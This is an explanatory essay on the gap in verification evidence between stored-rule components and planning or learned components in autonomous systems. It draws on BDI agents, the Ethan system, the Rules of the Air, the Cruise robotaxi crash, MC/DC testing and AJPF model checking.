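# The verification gap between rule-based components and planning or learning components in autonomous decision systems

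## The parts of an autonomous decision system, and what verifying them means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, satellites that correct their own orbits and robots that inspect nuclear plants are all autonomous to some degree. Engineers use such systems where people would be too far away, in danger or too slow, and for jobs so long and repetitive that people do them badly.

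In ordinary operation, many of these systems follow rules or stored plans. The designers foresaw the situation and wrote a response that they could test, or even prove something about, before turning the system on. In an exceptional case, no stored plan applies, or the system has tried the stored plan and it is not working, so the software has to find a new response. It may call a planner, a program that builds a sequence of actions from a goal and a model of the world. Or it may rely on a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data or rewards. Engineers tend to have far better evidence about rules and stored plans than about planners and learned components, and this difference is the verification gap.

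*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) works through a case that moves from rule-based behaviour to planning. An unmanned aircraft begins routine braking on the runway, but its brakes fail, and it may then have to choose what to hit.

### From the sensor to the brakes

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a layered design that many such aircraft, satellites and robots share. The bottom layer is the hardware, including sensors, motors and brakes. The control layer above it makes continuous adjustments; on an aircraft, this is the autopilot. The top layer is a decision-maker, which makes discrete choices, such as which airfield to fly to. Once the decision-maker has picked a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the decision-maker steps in again only if the destination changes or something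 goes wrong. Engineers call this design a hybrid architecture because it combines continuous control with discrete choices.

Suppose the aircraft has just landed. Perception software turns the stream of numbers from its sensors into short statements such as "the aircraft is on the runway", deliberately discarding much of the detail. The decision-maker rarely works with an exact speed or pressure. It works instead with alerts, each either present or absent, that a value has crossed a threshold. Much of Fisher, Dennis and Webster's argument depends on this simplification. The control layer can pass through a huge, possibly infinite, range of states, whereas the decision-maker moves among discrete situations that a computer can search.

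In their design the decision-maker is a rational agent, a program with explicit reasons for each choice. The usual way to build one is the BDI approach, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in the agent's store of information, which may be incomplete or wrong. A desire is a long-term goal. An intention is a goal the agent is pursuing, together with the steps queued for it. An engineer can look up which goal and beliefs led a BDI agent to an action. A neural network can also steer a machine without human help, but the reasons for its actions are hard to recover.

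The agent's stored plans have three parts. In the notation that Fisher, Dennis and Webster use (their own specimen concerns an agent that goes shopping when it has money and no food), a plan for the runway might read:

```
Goal(stop) : Belief(on_runway), Belief(not brakes_failed)
    <- Action(apply_brakes), +Belief(braking)
```

The trigger, before the colon, is the goal or event that makes the plan relevant. The guard, between the colon and the arrow, lists beliefs the agent must hold (or, with "not", must lack). The body, after the arrow, contains what to do and which beliefs to add afterwards. In each cycle, the agent takes in new perceptions and messages, picks an intention, looks for a plan whose trigger matches and whose guard holds, and carries out the next step. Here that step is an instruction to the control layer, which operates the brakes.

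If the brakes fail and the agent has already received an alert about the failure, the guard is false and the agent cannot select the plan. If it has not received an alert, the agent applies the brakes and the aircraft keeps rolling. Both cases are exceptional unless the designers stored another plan that works. In Ethan, the system behind the 2016 paper, an underlying planner then proposes candidate plans, each with a note of any collision it might cause and any rule of the air it would break. The agent picks the least bad plan according to a ranking (Dennis and Fisher, 2018, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*).

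### Symbolic and learned parts

Computer scientists roughly divide this software into symbolic methods, which work on explicit statements and rules that a person can read, and methods that Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, call "soft", which include machine learning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of about thirty specialists, describes the choice between the two as a compromise, since symbolic software is often easier to understand and verify, while learned software typically scales better. According to Charisi and colleagues, one reason symbolic systems scale less well is that someone has to write in any common sense they need, and reasoning takes more computing as the language used to express it gets richer.

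A stored plan is symbolic, and so is a traditional planner, since an engineer can read its goal and its model of the world. The planner is still hard to verify because the plan it produces did not exist when the engineers did their checking.

Learned components can be in use even when the rules cover the situation. Charisi and colleagues expect most real systems to use soft methods at least for sensing and movement, as when a household robot picks out walls and tables from a camera image. In the eleven case studies that Farrell and colleagues compare, machine learning is "not central" to eight, but it matters for perception in an underwater vehicle, which uses it to interpret sonar, and in a fire-fighting drone, which uses it to find the fire. So even in routine operation, a carefully checked rule may be applied to information that came from a neural network.

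### Five kinds of checking and one rule of the air

Before anyone can check a component there has to be a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Under the UK's Rules of the Air, two aircraft that meet head-on and risk colliding must both turn right. Fisher, Dennis and Webster turned this into a formula for their agent:

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes", so the formula requires that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. The formula omits two parts of the official rule, which applies only where there is danger of collision and binds both pilots.

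The simplest check is testing. Engineers fly the aircraft, or a simulation of it, towards an intruder at different speeds and in different weather, and record which way it turns. A flight test checks the sensors and the autopilot as well as the agent, and Charisi and colleagues think testing is likely to be crucial wherever a system includes real devices. But even if the aircraft correctly turns right in a thousand tests, it may not do so on the next approach, which could differ from all of them.

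*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) defines verification as establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements, which can be done by testing or by proof. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program meets its specification in every case the model covers. For example, Fisher, Dennis and Webster wrote an agent for an unmanned aircraft and a small simulated world around it, with a sensor unit that raised alerts about intruders, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller. They then verified a formula about this system with a model checker, a tool that explores every reachable state automatically.

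The proof covers only the agent's choice. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the agent flies straight on and the formula still holds. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge this limit. They argue that no model of the real world is exact, and that it is worth distinguishing an agent that knowingly picks a dangerous option from one that does so because of bad information. We judge human pilots in much the same way. The distinction does not make the people in the other aircraft safer, and the paper treats the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as a separate question that needs its own analysis.

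Validation checks whether the system does what people want when it is in use. A regulator might object that the formula sends the aircraft to the right for an object that poses no danger. A proof would not catch this, because it shows only that the system satisfies the formula.

Dennis and Fisher found a starker case in their own smart-home program, which followed the principle of double effect. Under this doctrine from Catholic theology, among other conditions, a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. They gave "lights on" a value of −1, for the resources used, and "people are safe" a value of +10. They then considered a fire at night, when people could see to leave only if the lights were on. Because a bad consequence was now the means to a good one, the program ruled out the evacuation. The program had followed the doctrine, but its designers had not foreseen this result of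 combining the doctrine with their numbers. They suspect that many people would have approved the same model without noticing the problem.

Assurance is the work of assembling evidence into an argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The argument and its evidence together are called the assurance case. The assurance case for the head-on rule has to cover several components. Engineers can describe each one by an assumption/guarantee contract, which states that if certain conditions hold beforehand, certain others will hold afterwards. The perception software might guarantee an alert for any aircraft within a given distance in clear air. The agent assumes the alert and guarantees a command to turn right, and the autopilot assumes the command and guarantees the turn. In fog, the assumption of clear air fails, so the alert is no longer guaranteed. The proof about the agent is still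 valid, but it no longer supports the claim that the aircraft will turn.

The "stated use" matters because, as Farrell and colleagues observe, many deployed systems are reliable only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which their engineers intended them. They also consider it an open question how to combine the results of different techniques into one defensible argument, or even how to be sure that two techniques have checked the same property.

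Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe certification as a negotiation in which the applicant tries to convince a legal authority that it has explored the relevant safety requirements and dealt with them properly. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues emphasize verification against essential requirements that a regulator sets. For the head-on rule, the authority would want to know whether the unmanned aircraft gives way at least as well as a piloted one.

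When engineers argue that an ordinary aircraft is safe, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, and they rarely examine the pilot's decisions further. If an agent replaces the pilot, they can examine its choices directly. Fisher, Dennis and Webster rightly count this as an advantage of their approach, though it depends on a readable program making the choices.

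### Built-in ethics and explicit ethics

None of these checks is specific to ethics. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, offers a classification that helps show where ethics enters. The weakest category, the ethical impact agent, covers anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples include a device that warns a pilot of another aircraft on a collision path and a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have traits such as consciousness and free will.

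The distinction that matters for software is between implicitly and explicitly ethical systems. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe an implicitly ethical system as one that makes ethical decisions because of how people specified and designed it, and an explicitly ethical system as one that considers right and wrong when deciding. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and that a single agent can be of more than one kind.

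The unmanned aircraft is of both kinds. When it turns right to avoid an intruder, the formula it follows contains no reference to harm, because the people who wrote the Rules of the Air had already considered it. The ethics is explicit when Ethan compares plans by what each would hit. In 2007 Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic. By 2018 Dennis and Fisher could survey several implemented systems, including a "governor" for autonomous weapons that vetoes any use of force that violates a prohibition. Their criterion was weaker than Moor's, however, requiring only that a system reason explicitly about ethical concepts.

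The verification gap affects both implicit and explicit ethics. Implicit ethics is only as good as the checking behind the design, and newly built plans and trained networks have usually been checked less. An agent with explicit ethics can follow its ranking perfectly and still choose the worst plan if the planner has failed to note that people are standing on the runway.

Dennis and Fisher describe the gap in their 2018 survey when they discuss Ethan. Ethan's designers treated the system's reasoning as ethical by default in normal circumstances, because they assumed that testing or verification had already guaranteed the right properties. In exceptional circumstances the system might need planning or learning, which are inherently hard to verify. The part that handles unexpected situations has therefore been checked much less thoroughly than the part that handles expected ones.

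This is a gap in evidence, and the unchecked part does not necessarily behave worse. A planner may find a better way off the runway than any engineer would have thought to write down, and the smart home's readable rules would have kept people inside a burning house. But Dennis and Fisher could trace that mistake to one number and one clause of a doctrine. Charisi and colleagues point out that it is often unclear why a machine-learning system learned one solution rather than another.

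## Why ordinary operation is assumed ethical and exceptional cases are not

Ethan's designers, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, published *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* in 2013, before the journal article. The paper assumes that in normal circumstances the agent's existing plans are "ethical by default" and have been formally verified against the Rules of the Air. Its designers expect problems when the agent has no plan available or has tried a plan that does not appear to be working. In both situations, the agent turns to the planner.

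The brake failure illustrates the first trigger. In the 2013 version, the aircraft is lining up for take-off, and the agent can use its stored plans for that stage only if it believes that all is well. When it learns that the brakes have failed, it can no longer use them. The planner offers three routes, and the agent turns left, which takes the aircraft through the runway lights. A right turn would have taken it towards a member of staff who had strayed onto the airfield, and going straight on would have taken it into the path of a manned aircraft crossing the runway.

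The second trigger appears when an intruder approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules require, and waits for a set time, but the intruder keeps coming instead of taking the expected evasive action. Ethan removes a plan from the list once the agent has used it for the current goal, and every other stored plan would only turn the aircraft right again. The agent therefore calls the planner. The agent then tries a left turn, which the intruder matches, and returns to base.

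If the agent waits too long, it may have no room left to turn, because two aircraft flying towards each other at 100 knots each close the distance between them by about 100 metres every second. If it gives up too early, it breaks a rule that the other pilot was about to obey.

### The argument behind the assumption

Dennis and colleagues assume that stored plans are ethical and do not argue for it. Their remarks about pilots and programmers suggest an argument along these lines:

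1. The rules of the air, or of the road, already embody a social compromise about how people should share risk.
2. People who knew those rules wrote the stored plans.
3. Engineers can check the stored plans against the rules before anyone uses the system.
4. An agent therefore acts ethically if it follows a stored plan whenever one applies and is working.
5. A plan made on the spot has no human author, and nobody has checked it in advance.
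6. So the agent needs explicit ethical reasoning only when its stored plans run out.

Human pilots do not have to meet this standard. Dennis and colleagues observe that society assumes, without proof, that a civilian pilot does not intend to commit murder and will disregard the Rules of the Air if necessary to save lives. They regard this trust as unavoidable because human behaviour is so opaque, whereas engineers can inspect an agent's choices.

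Dennis and colleagues cite Matteo Turilli's argument that a machine's ethics has to take the form of constraints on its actions, because penalties have no effect on it, whereas people can choose to break a norm and accept the penalty. Ethan softens these constraints by letting the agent violate an ethical concern if no other option is more ethical.

The comparison with pilots also raises a difficulty for step 4. A good pilot who sees that obeying a rule would kill someone breaks the rule immediately, whereas Ethan's agent has to obey the rule first and find out that it did not work.

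### Do the rules settle the ethics of an ordinary journey?

The rule that pilots approaching head-on both turn right fits the argument well. The direction hardly matters as long as all pilots turn the same way, and neither pilot bears more of the danger than the other, so an agent can follow the rule without thinking about ethics.

The assumption that ordinary operation is ethical is harder to apply to driving, because much of ordinary driving consists of small decisions about how much risk to impose on whom. Giving a cyclist an extra half-metre moves the car closer to oncoming traffic, and slowing down for a child on the pavement delays everyone behind. These choices are not dilemmas and are usually legal either way, but over millions of journeys they affect who gets hurt.

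Suppose a car is about to pass a pedestrian on its left and a cyclist on its right. If it stays in the middle of its lane, the pedestrian's risk of injury is 3 in 100 million and the cyclist's is 2 in 100 million (these numbers are invented). If it moves to the right, the risks are 1 and 3.5. Moving over reduces the total risk from 5 to 4.5 but raises the highest individual risk from 3 to 3.5. Ordinary traffic rules don't determine which position the car should take. A designer who wants to minimize total harm will move the car, while one who wants to protect the person most at risk will keep it in the middle.

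On this view, ethical reasoning cannot wait for an exceptional case, because the car has been distributing risk since it left the depot.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 partly supports the objection. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports commissioned by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the robotaxi. The robotaxi was waiting empty at a red light, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. A machine-learning model in the robotaxi's software predicted that she would cross its lane and be out of the way in time, and the car kept accelerating. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, the car's speed rose from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, which multiplied its kinetic energy by six.

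She left the lane in time. The car then moved slightly to the right, possibly because of her. A bicycle lane ran along that side of the street ahead.

Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's vehicle code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise all due care, and to slow down or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. A driver who relies on a prediction like the car's has less time to react if the pedestrian trips or turns back, which weakens the defense that no other action was necessary because the prediction was correct.

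Defenders of written rules have a good reply to this objection. California had a rule for this situation, and engineers could have stored and checked a plan that slowed the car for anyone in a crosswalk. On this reading, the car took the risk because it used a learned prediction where it could have used a rule.

Traffic law settles many of the ethical questions in ordinary driving, such as who gives way, who stops and how fast anyone may go. However, it also requires "all due care", which a computer can apply only as a number, and the law does not give one. An engineer who decides that the car must slow to 5 miles per hour is deciding how much delay to accept for a pedestrian's safety. That decision is at least written down, so a regulator can see it and disagree. Traffic law therefore leaves some ethical choices to designers, who will make them without noticing if they assume the law is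 complete. This does not show that a car must deliberate about ethics at every crosswalk.

### Where the ethics sits in the system

In the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis distinguishes constraint-based ethical systems from global ones. Designers of a constraint-based system assume that not all of its reasoning involves ethics, so they put the ethics in a subsystem that guides or constrains the rest. A global system treats every decision as an ethical one. Dennis's group has worked on both, according to her later slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023).

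Ethan is constraint-based, and the slides describe its ethical reasoning as a "fall back". Other constraint-based systems consult the ethical part far more often. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "governor" that predicts the likely outcomes of a robot's options, then applies a logic of safety and ethics to prune them to the most ethical. It can do this before the robot runs out of plans.

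A robot controlled by GenEth, which learns ethical preferences from ethicists' judgements, comes closer to the global design. Dennis and Fisher describe simulations in which the robot chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and alerting an overseer. It continually compared these actions on features such as minimizing harm and respecting autonomy, so even the decision to recharge was partly ethical.

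Dennis and Fisher think that most everyday situations, such as answering the front door, involve at most one ethical consideration. If they are right, a global system does a lot of unnecessary work, and its designers have to verify ethical reasoning throughout the program. Their assumption seems reasonable for an aircraft cruising in empty airspace, but much less so for a car in a city, where there is nearly always someone it could endanger.

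### Human authors and advance checks

The argument also relies on people having written the plans. This matters because people can explain what their plans are for, but it is weak evidence that the plans are right. Specialists in machine ethics wrote the program for the smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire at night. Dennis and Fisher use the case to challenge the idea that a system is "correct by construction" once the people it affects have approved its values. The researchers who built the program could not at first agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, so that this bad consequence is no longer the means of getting people out.

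The 2013 paper itself contains a smaller example. In its text, worse violations get higher numbers, so in the brake-failure case a collision with a manned aircraft gets a 4 and damage to the agent's own aircraft gets a 1. The program printed on a later page has these numbers reversed. An agent that followed the printed numbers under the paper's definition would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in preparing the listing, because the listing for the intruder case has the numbers in the right order. But a human author can easily make this mistake, and it is hard to spot by reading.

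Checking is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the proofs behind the phrase "ethical by default" covered only a small subset of the Rules of the Air, which run to about fifty pages. The 2013 paper also assumes that the designers know every context in which the aircraft will operate, and that it is in only one context at a time. In the prototype, the contexts are phases of flight, such as lining up or cruising. Assuming a single context is tolerable for an aircraft, which cannot taxi and cruise at once, but a car can be passing a school, following an ambulance and recovering from a minor collision at the same time.

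A proof that a plan follows the Rules of the Air shows that it is lawful, but not necessarily that it is ethical. Dennis and colleagues plainly distinguish the two, since they open their paper by asking about the unwritten limits that society expects pilots to respect. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 wording of the assumption refers to "appropriate ethical properties", which is broader than conformity with the Rules, so proofs about the Rules alone do not establish the assumption.

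Nobody has checked the plans made on the spot in advance, but the prototype cannot show how much that matters, because Dennis and colleagues did not build a general planner. They used "hard-coded pseudo-planners" made for each scenario, so people had written the supposedly new plans in advance too. The lack of advance checking is a real disadvantage, but its severity varies. Software could compare a new route with the same rules just before the aircraft follows it, if there is time and if the planner's model of the runway is accurate.

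### A stored plan that applies and should not be used

Neither trigger covers a stored plan that fits the situation and has not yet failed but is still the wrong thing to do. Suppose a glider is climbing on the aircraft's right when the intruder appears ahead. The guard on the stored plan checks the phase of flight and whether the agent already has a route, but not what lies to the right. Unless the route-planning software accounts for the glider, the agent turns towards it. A left turn becomes an option only after the right turn has failed, which may be too late to avoid a collision.

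The rest of the Cruise crash followed this pattern. After crossing the robotaxi's lane, the pedestrian stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it reached her, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

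Cruise (2024) filed the commissioned reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes of the crash. Both reports deserve some caution. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on Cruise's documents, data and staff, and the public version of its analysis has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports give the most favourable account possible.

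Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. Koopman, citing a different page of Exponent's analysis, writes that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. This is plausible, because stopping in that distance from 18.4 miles per hour takes a deceleration of a little over 0.5 g, or about 0.7 g if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and a car with good tyres on a dry road can brake that hard.

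The findings about the pull-over count against Cruise, so there is less reason to suspect them of bias. Exponent traced the second movement to a stored response to collisions. The software estimated how severe a collision was, partly from what the car had hit and on which side, and then selected a way of stopping. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was wrongly labelled on its map, so the software rejected the location and the car drove on.

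The milder response is easy to defend in general, because a car that has had a minor bump should not stay stopped in traffic. Koopman notes that Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded vehicles that blocked the streets. The rule balanced the interests of the people involved in a collision against those of everyone else on the road, which is the kind of compromise that the argument for stored plans relies on.

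If Cruise's software had used Ethan's two triggers, neither would have stopped the car from setting off with a person trapped underneath. The software had a plan available, and the plan could not have failed because the car had not tried it yet, so the situation would have counted as ordinary operation. The designers had clearly not foreseen such a case, and Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in an incident like this. Yet the software matched the situation to one that they had foreseen. Ordinary operation depends on what the designers anticipated, but the system uses its own beliefs to determine whether it is in ordinary operation, and those beliefs can be false. In 2016, Dennis and colleagues claimed only that Ethan chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

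Something like the second trigger did eventually stop the car, but a trigger that waits for a plan to fail is of little use when the failure itself injures someone. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and one wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car, although it never detected that someone was underneath. The car had been moving for about four seconds when the fault registered. Quinn Emanuel's report indicates that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

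Would a better guard have kept the car still? It depends on how the engineers phrased it. Ethan's agent concludes that all is well if it does not believe that the brakes have failed. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, which means that a program treats whatever it cannot establish as false. Cruise's software was not written in this notation, but two versions of a plan for pulling over show the difference:

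```
Goal(clear_lane) : Belief(side_impact), Belief(not person_beneath)
    <- Action(pull_over)

Goal(clear_lane) : Belief(side_impact), Belief(everyone_located)
    <- Action(pull_over)
```

The first version would have let the car move. Its sensors briefly detected the pedestrian's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them, so it did not register anyone beneath the car. The second version would have held the car in place, provided that the software had kept a record of losing track of a pedestrian a moment earlier. Koopman recommends something close to this, writing that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves. The car would then sometimes block a street because it had lost track of someone who walked away, but that seems acceptable after a collision.

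A governor that reviews every option would fix part of the problem, since it would have examined the pull-over before the car began it. But it would have relied on the same false belief about a side impact, and might well have approved the pull-over. Catching that belief would take a monitor that looks for signs that the system's assumptions no longer hold. This case had such signs. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

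### When ordinary operation is itself planned or learned

Investigators could find and criticize the stored response in Cruise's car. Some other systems have no such stored response, because the same learned process produces both routine actions and responses to emergencies. One example is an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. Another is a language-model agent, a program in which a model trained on text chooses each step, such as which file to open or which command to run.

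Very little of the argument for ordinary operation applies to such systems. The training data may reflect traffic rules or people's violations of them, but no programmer wrote the plans, and no finished plan existed for anyone to check. The first trigger also loses its meaning. One could say that it always fires, because there is never a stored plan, or that it never fires, because the model always produces some answer. The second trigger still partly applies, because software can detect that an attempt is not working, as when an agent's program fails a test.

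Developers can put some rules back, for example by giving a language-model agent written instructions or forbidding certain commands. A ban that ordinary software enforces is a rule-based component, which engineers can check like any other. But a written instruction is an input to a learned component, so engineers still need evidence of whether the model will follow it.

Trust in such systems tends to rest on their record. According to Quinn Emanuel's report in Cruise's filing, the crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars, and the company's chief executive called it an "extremely rare event" when he justified keeping the fleet on the road. A record of that length is good evidence about ordinary journeys, but it contains almost no information about what a car does when a person is underneath it.

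Dennis and Fisher note that if a system learns an explicit set of rules, existing verification methods can be applied to those rules. If its ethical behaviour is only implicit in what it learned from data, proof may be beyond current capabilities, and they suggest testing instead. Charisi and colleagues expect learning to make both proof and testing difficult, especially when the system is learning new ethical principles.

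*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI's development, with a configurable order of priorities for resolving conflicts. This would at least remove the assumption that ordinary behaviour needs no ethical scrutiny. But the proof about Ethan, which the paper cites as a precedent, concerned an agent with a handful of labelled plans and a written ranking, neither of which exists in a network that converts camera images directly into steering commands.

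## How rule-based components are tested and model-checked

The evidence for stored plans comes mainly from testing and model checking.

### Testing a rule with three conditions

Suppose an aircraft has a rule to apply the brakes if the aircraft is on the runway and either the agent has a goal to stop or air traffic control has told the aircraft to hold. Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

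Structural coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests exercises. Statement coverage, a weak version, only requires the tests to run every line, so a single test in which the aircraft brakes is enough. Decision coverage requires the rule as a whole to come out both true and false. Two tests achieve this if the agent has a goal to stop in both, and the aircraft is on the runway in one and in the air in the other. But neither test includes an order to hold, so both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten that condition.

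Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. In its basic form, every condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and give different results. Four tests are enough for this rule:

| Test | On runway | Goal to stop | Told to hold | Brakes applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

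Tests 1 and 2 show that being on the runway matters, tests 1 and 3 show that the goal matters, and tests 3 and 4 show that the order to hold matters. A rule with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 such tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires this kind of testing, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical software.

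Test coverage has a clear meaning for rule-based components because a person wrote each condition to affect the result. If no test shows that a condition, such as an order to hold, changes the result, either the engineers have missed a test or the condition has no effect. They can find out which by reading the rule.

Tests with full coverage can still miss mistakes. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of" instead of "at least one of", all four tests would pass, but the aircraft would not brake when it had both a goal to stop and an order to hold. Coverage also cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of. This rule, for example, does not check whether the brakes work. Finally, the tests cover one decision at one moment, but some faults in agent programs appear only after a long sequence of decisions.

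### Replacing the sensors with every combination of beliefs

Dennis explains model checking with an even smaller program, whose agent has two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. To check the program, engineers disconnect the sensors and have the model checker supply the beliefs.

The property to check is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. In temporal logic, this becomes:

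□(B obstacle → ◇A stop)

As before, the box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The diamond means "eventually", and A means "the agent does".

The agent can hold four combinations of beliefs about an obstacle and a path. With neither, no rule applies, and with only a path, the agent follows it. The property holds trivially in both cases. With only an obstacle, the agent stops. With both, both rules apply, so the result depends on how the program chooses between them. If it uses the first rule that applies, the agent stops. If someone then swaps the two rules, the agent follows the path towards the obstacle, and the model checker reports that run as a counterexample. Testing an obstacle and a path separately would have missed this error.

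Beliefs can change after every action, so the model checker has to branch at each step. Ten steps allow more than a million sequences of beliefs. The checker records the states it has reached and abandons any branch that returns to one of them, so it does not have to follow every sequence. The search ends as long as the number of states is finite. A rule that something must never happen fails as soon as the search reaches one bad state. A rule that something must eventually happen fails only on an endless run, which in a program with finitely many states means a loop in which the agent never does it.

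Some combinations may never occur in reality. A proof that includes them is still valid, since a property that holds for every combination also holds for the ones that do occur. But including them can cause false alarms. A counterexample might require the aircraft to be taxiing and cruising at once, and engineers then have to add an assumption that rules this out.

### AJPF and its belief operators

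Much of the research on verifying BDI agents uses the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It extends Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine and explores each way the program could continue. AJPF does the same for programs in agent languages such as Gwendolen, which is built on Java. Because AJPF checks the agent program itself, engineers don't have to build a separate model that might not match the program.

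Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, set out the operators that AJPF adds to temporal logic. Besides B and A, there are G for a goal, I for an intention and ID for an intention to take a particular action. (Some papers write D instead of A.) P is for a percept, something true in the agent's environment. Replacing B with P in the obstacle property gives a much stronger requirement:

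□(P obstacle → ◇A stop)

The agent now has to stop for every obstacle in its environment, including any that its perception software misses. This requirement still covers only the model of the environment that engineers wrote for the check, usually a short Java program.

The action part of the formula has a similar limit, because "A stop" is true once the agent gives the instruction to stop, even if the brakes have failed. A successful check of the original property proves only that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop, whichever of the other modelled beliefs it has.

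### The Rules of the Air

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, used AJPF to check the Executive, the agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft. The Executive handles eleven phases of flight, from waiting on the ramp to taxiing at the destination. It requests information from seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensor, the air traffic control link and a route planner. This stops the subsystems from flooding the Executive with messages and leaves the model checker with fewer states to explore.

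The paper lists 23 properties. Some formalize the Rules of the Air, and others come from interviews with experts about airmanship, which covers what a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. One of the properties is:

□(B intruder → ◇B phase(emergency_avoid))

Webster and colleagues use one formula for three rules: turn right when approaching head-on, take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and do not fly close enough to create a danger of one. The formula requires that whenever the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has switched to the emergency avoidance phase.

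The formula does not specify a right turn. After the Executive changes phase, the route planner works out how to get around the intruder, and Webster and colleagues assume that it always picks a route that avoids other aircraft. They proved that the agent decides to avoid the intruder, but the direction of the turn depends on software they did not verify. So even in ordinary operation, a "verified" rule can rely on a planner. "Eventually" is also a weak requirement because it sets no deadline, and a pilot may have only seconds.

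Model checking found a fault that simulated flights had missed. One property required the Executive to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, so that an old reading could not remain beside a new one. AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds and only 28 states. The error trace ended with the aircraft parked at its destination, so the engineers first checked the landing plans, which were fine. They later found that the Executive received a fuel reading at three points in the mission and deleted it at only two. The missing deletion was near the start, when the agent was planning to taxi.

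With two fuel levels in its memory, the Executive could have approved a route that the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly. The simulated aircraft had always carried plenty of fuel, so the fault had never mattered. The engineers added the missing deletion to one plan and ran the check again. AJPF explored 365 states in just under two hours and found no errors.

### Vehicle platoons

Deadlines matter more in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016), which studies lines of vehicles that follow a lead vehicle driven by a professional. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells the vehicle that will be behind it to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres, then approves the request. The joining driver changes lane manually, then software takes over the speed, followed by the steering.

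One requirement in a vehicle platoon is that a vehicle must not start changing lane until the platoon leader has agreed. The model checker AJPF took around 12 hours to verify the vehicle's agent, even though the agent had relatively few perceptions. AJPF could not check time limits, and it was too slow to verify a whole platoon.

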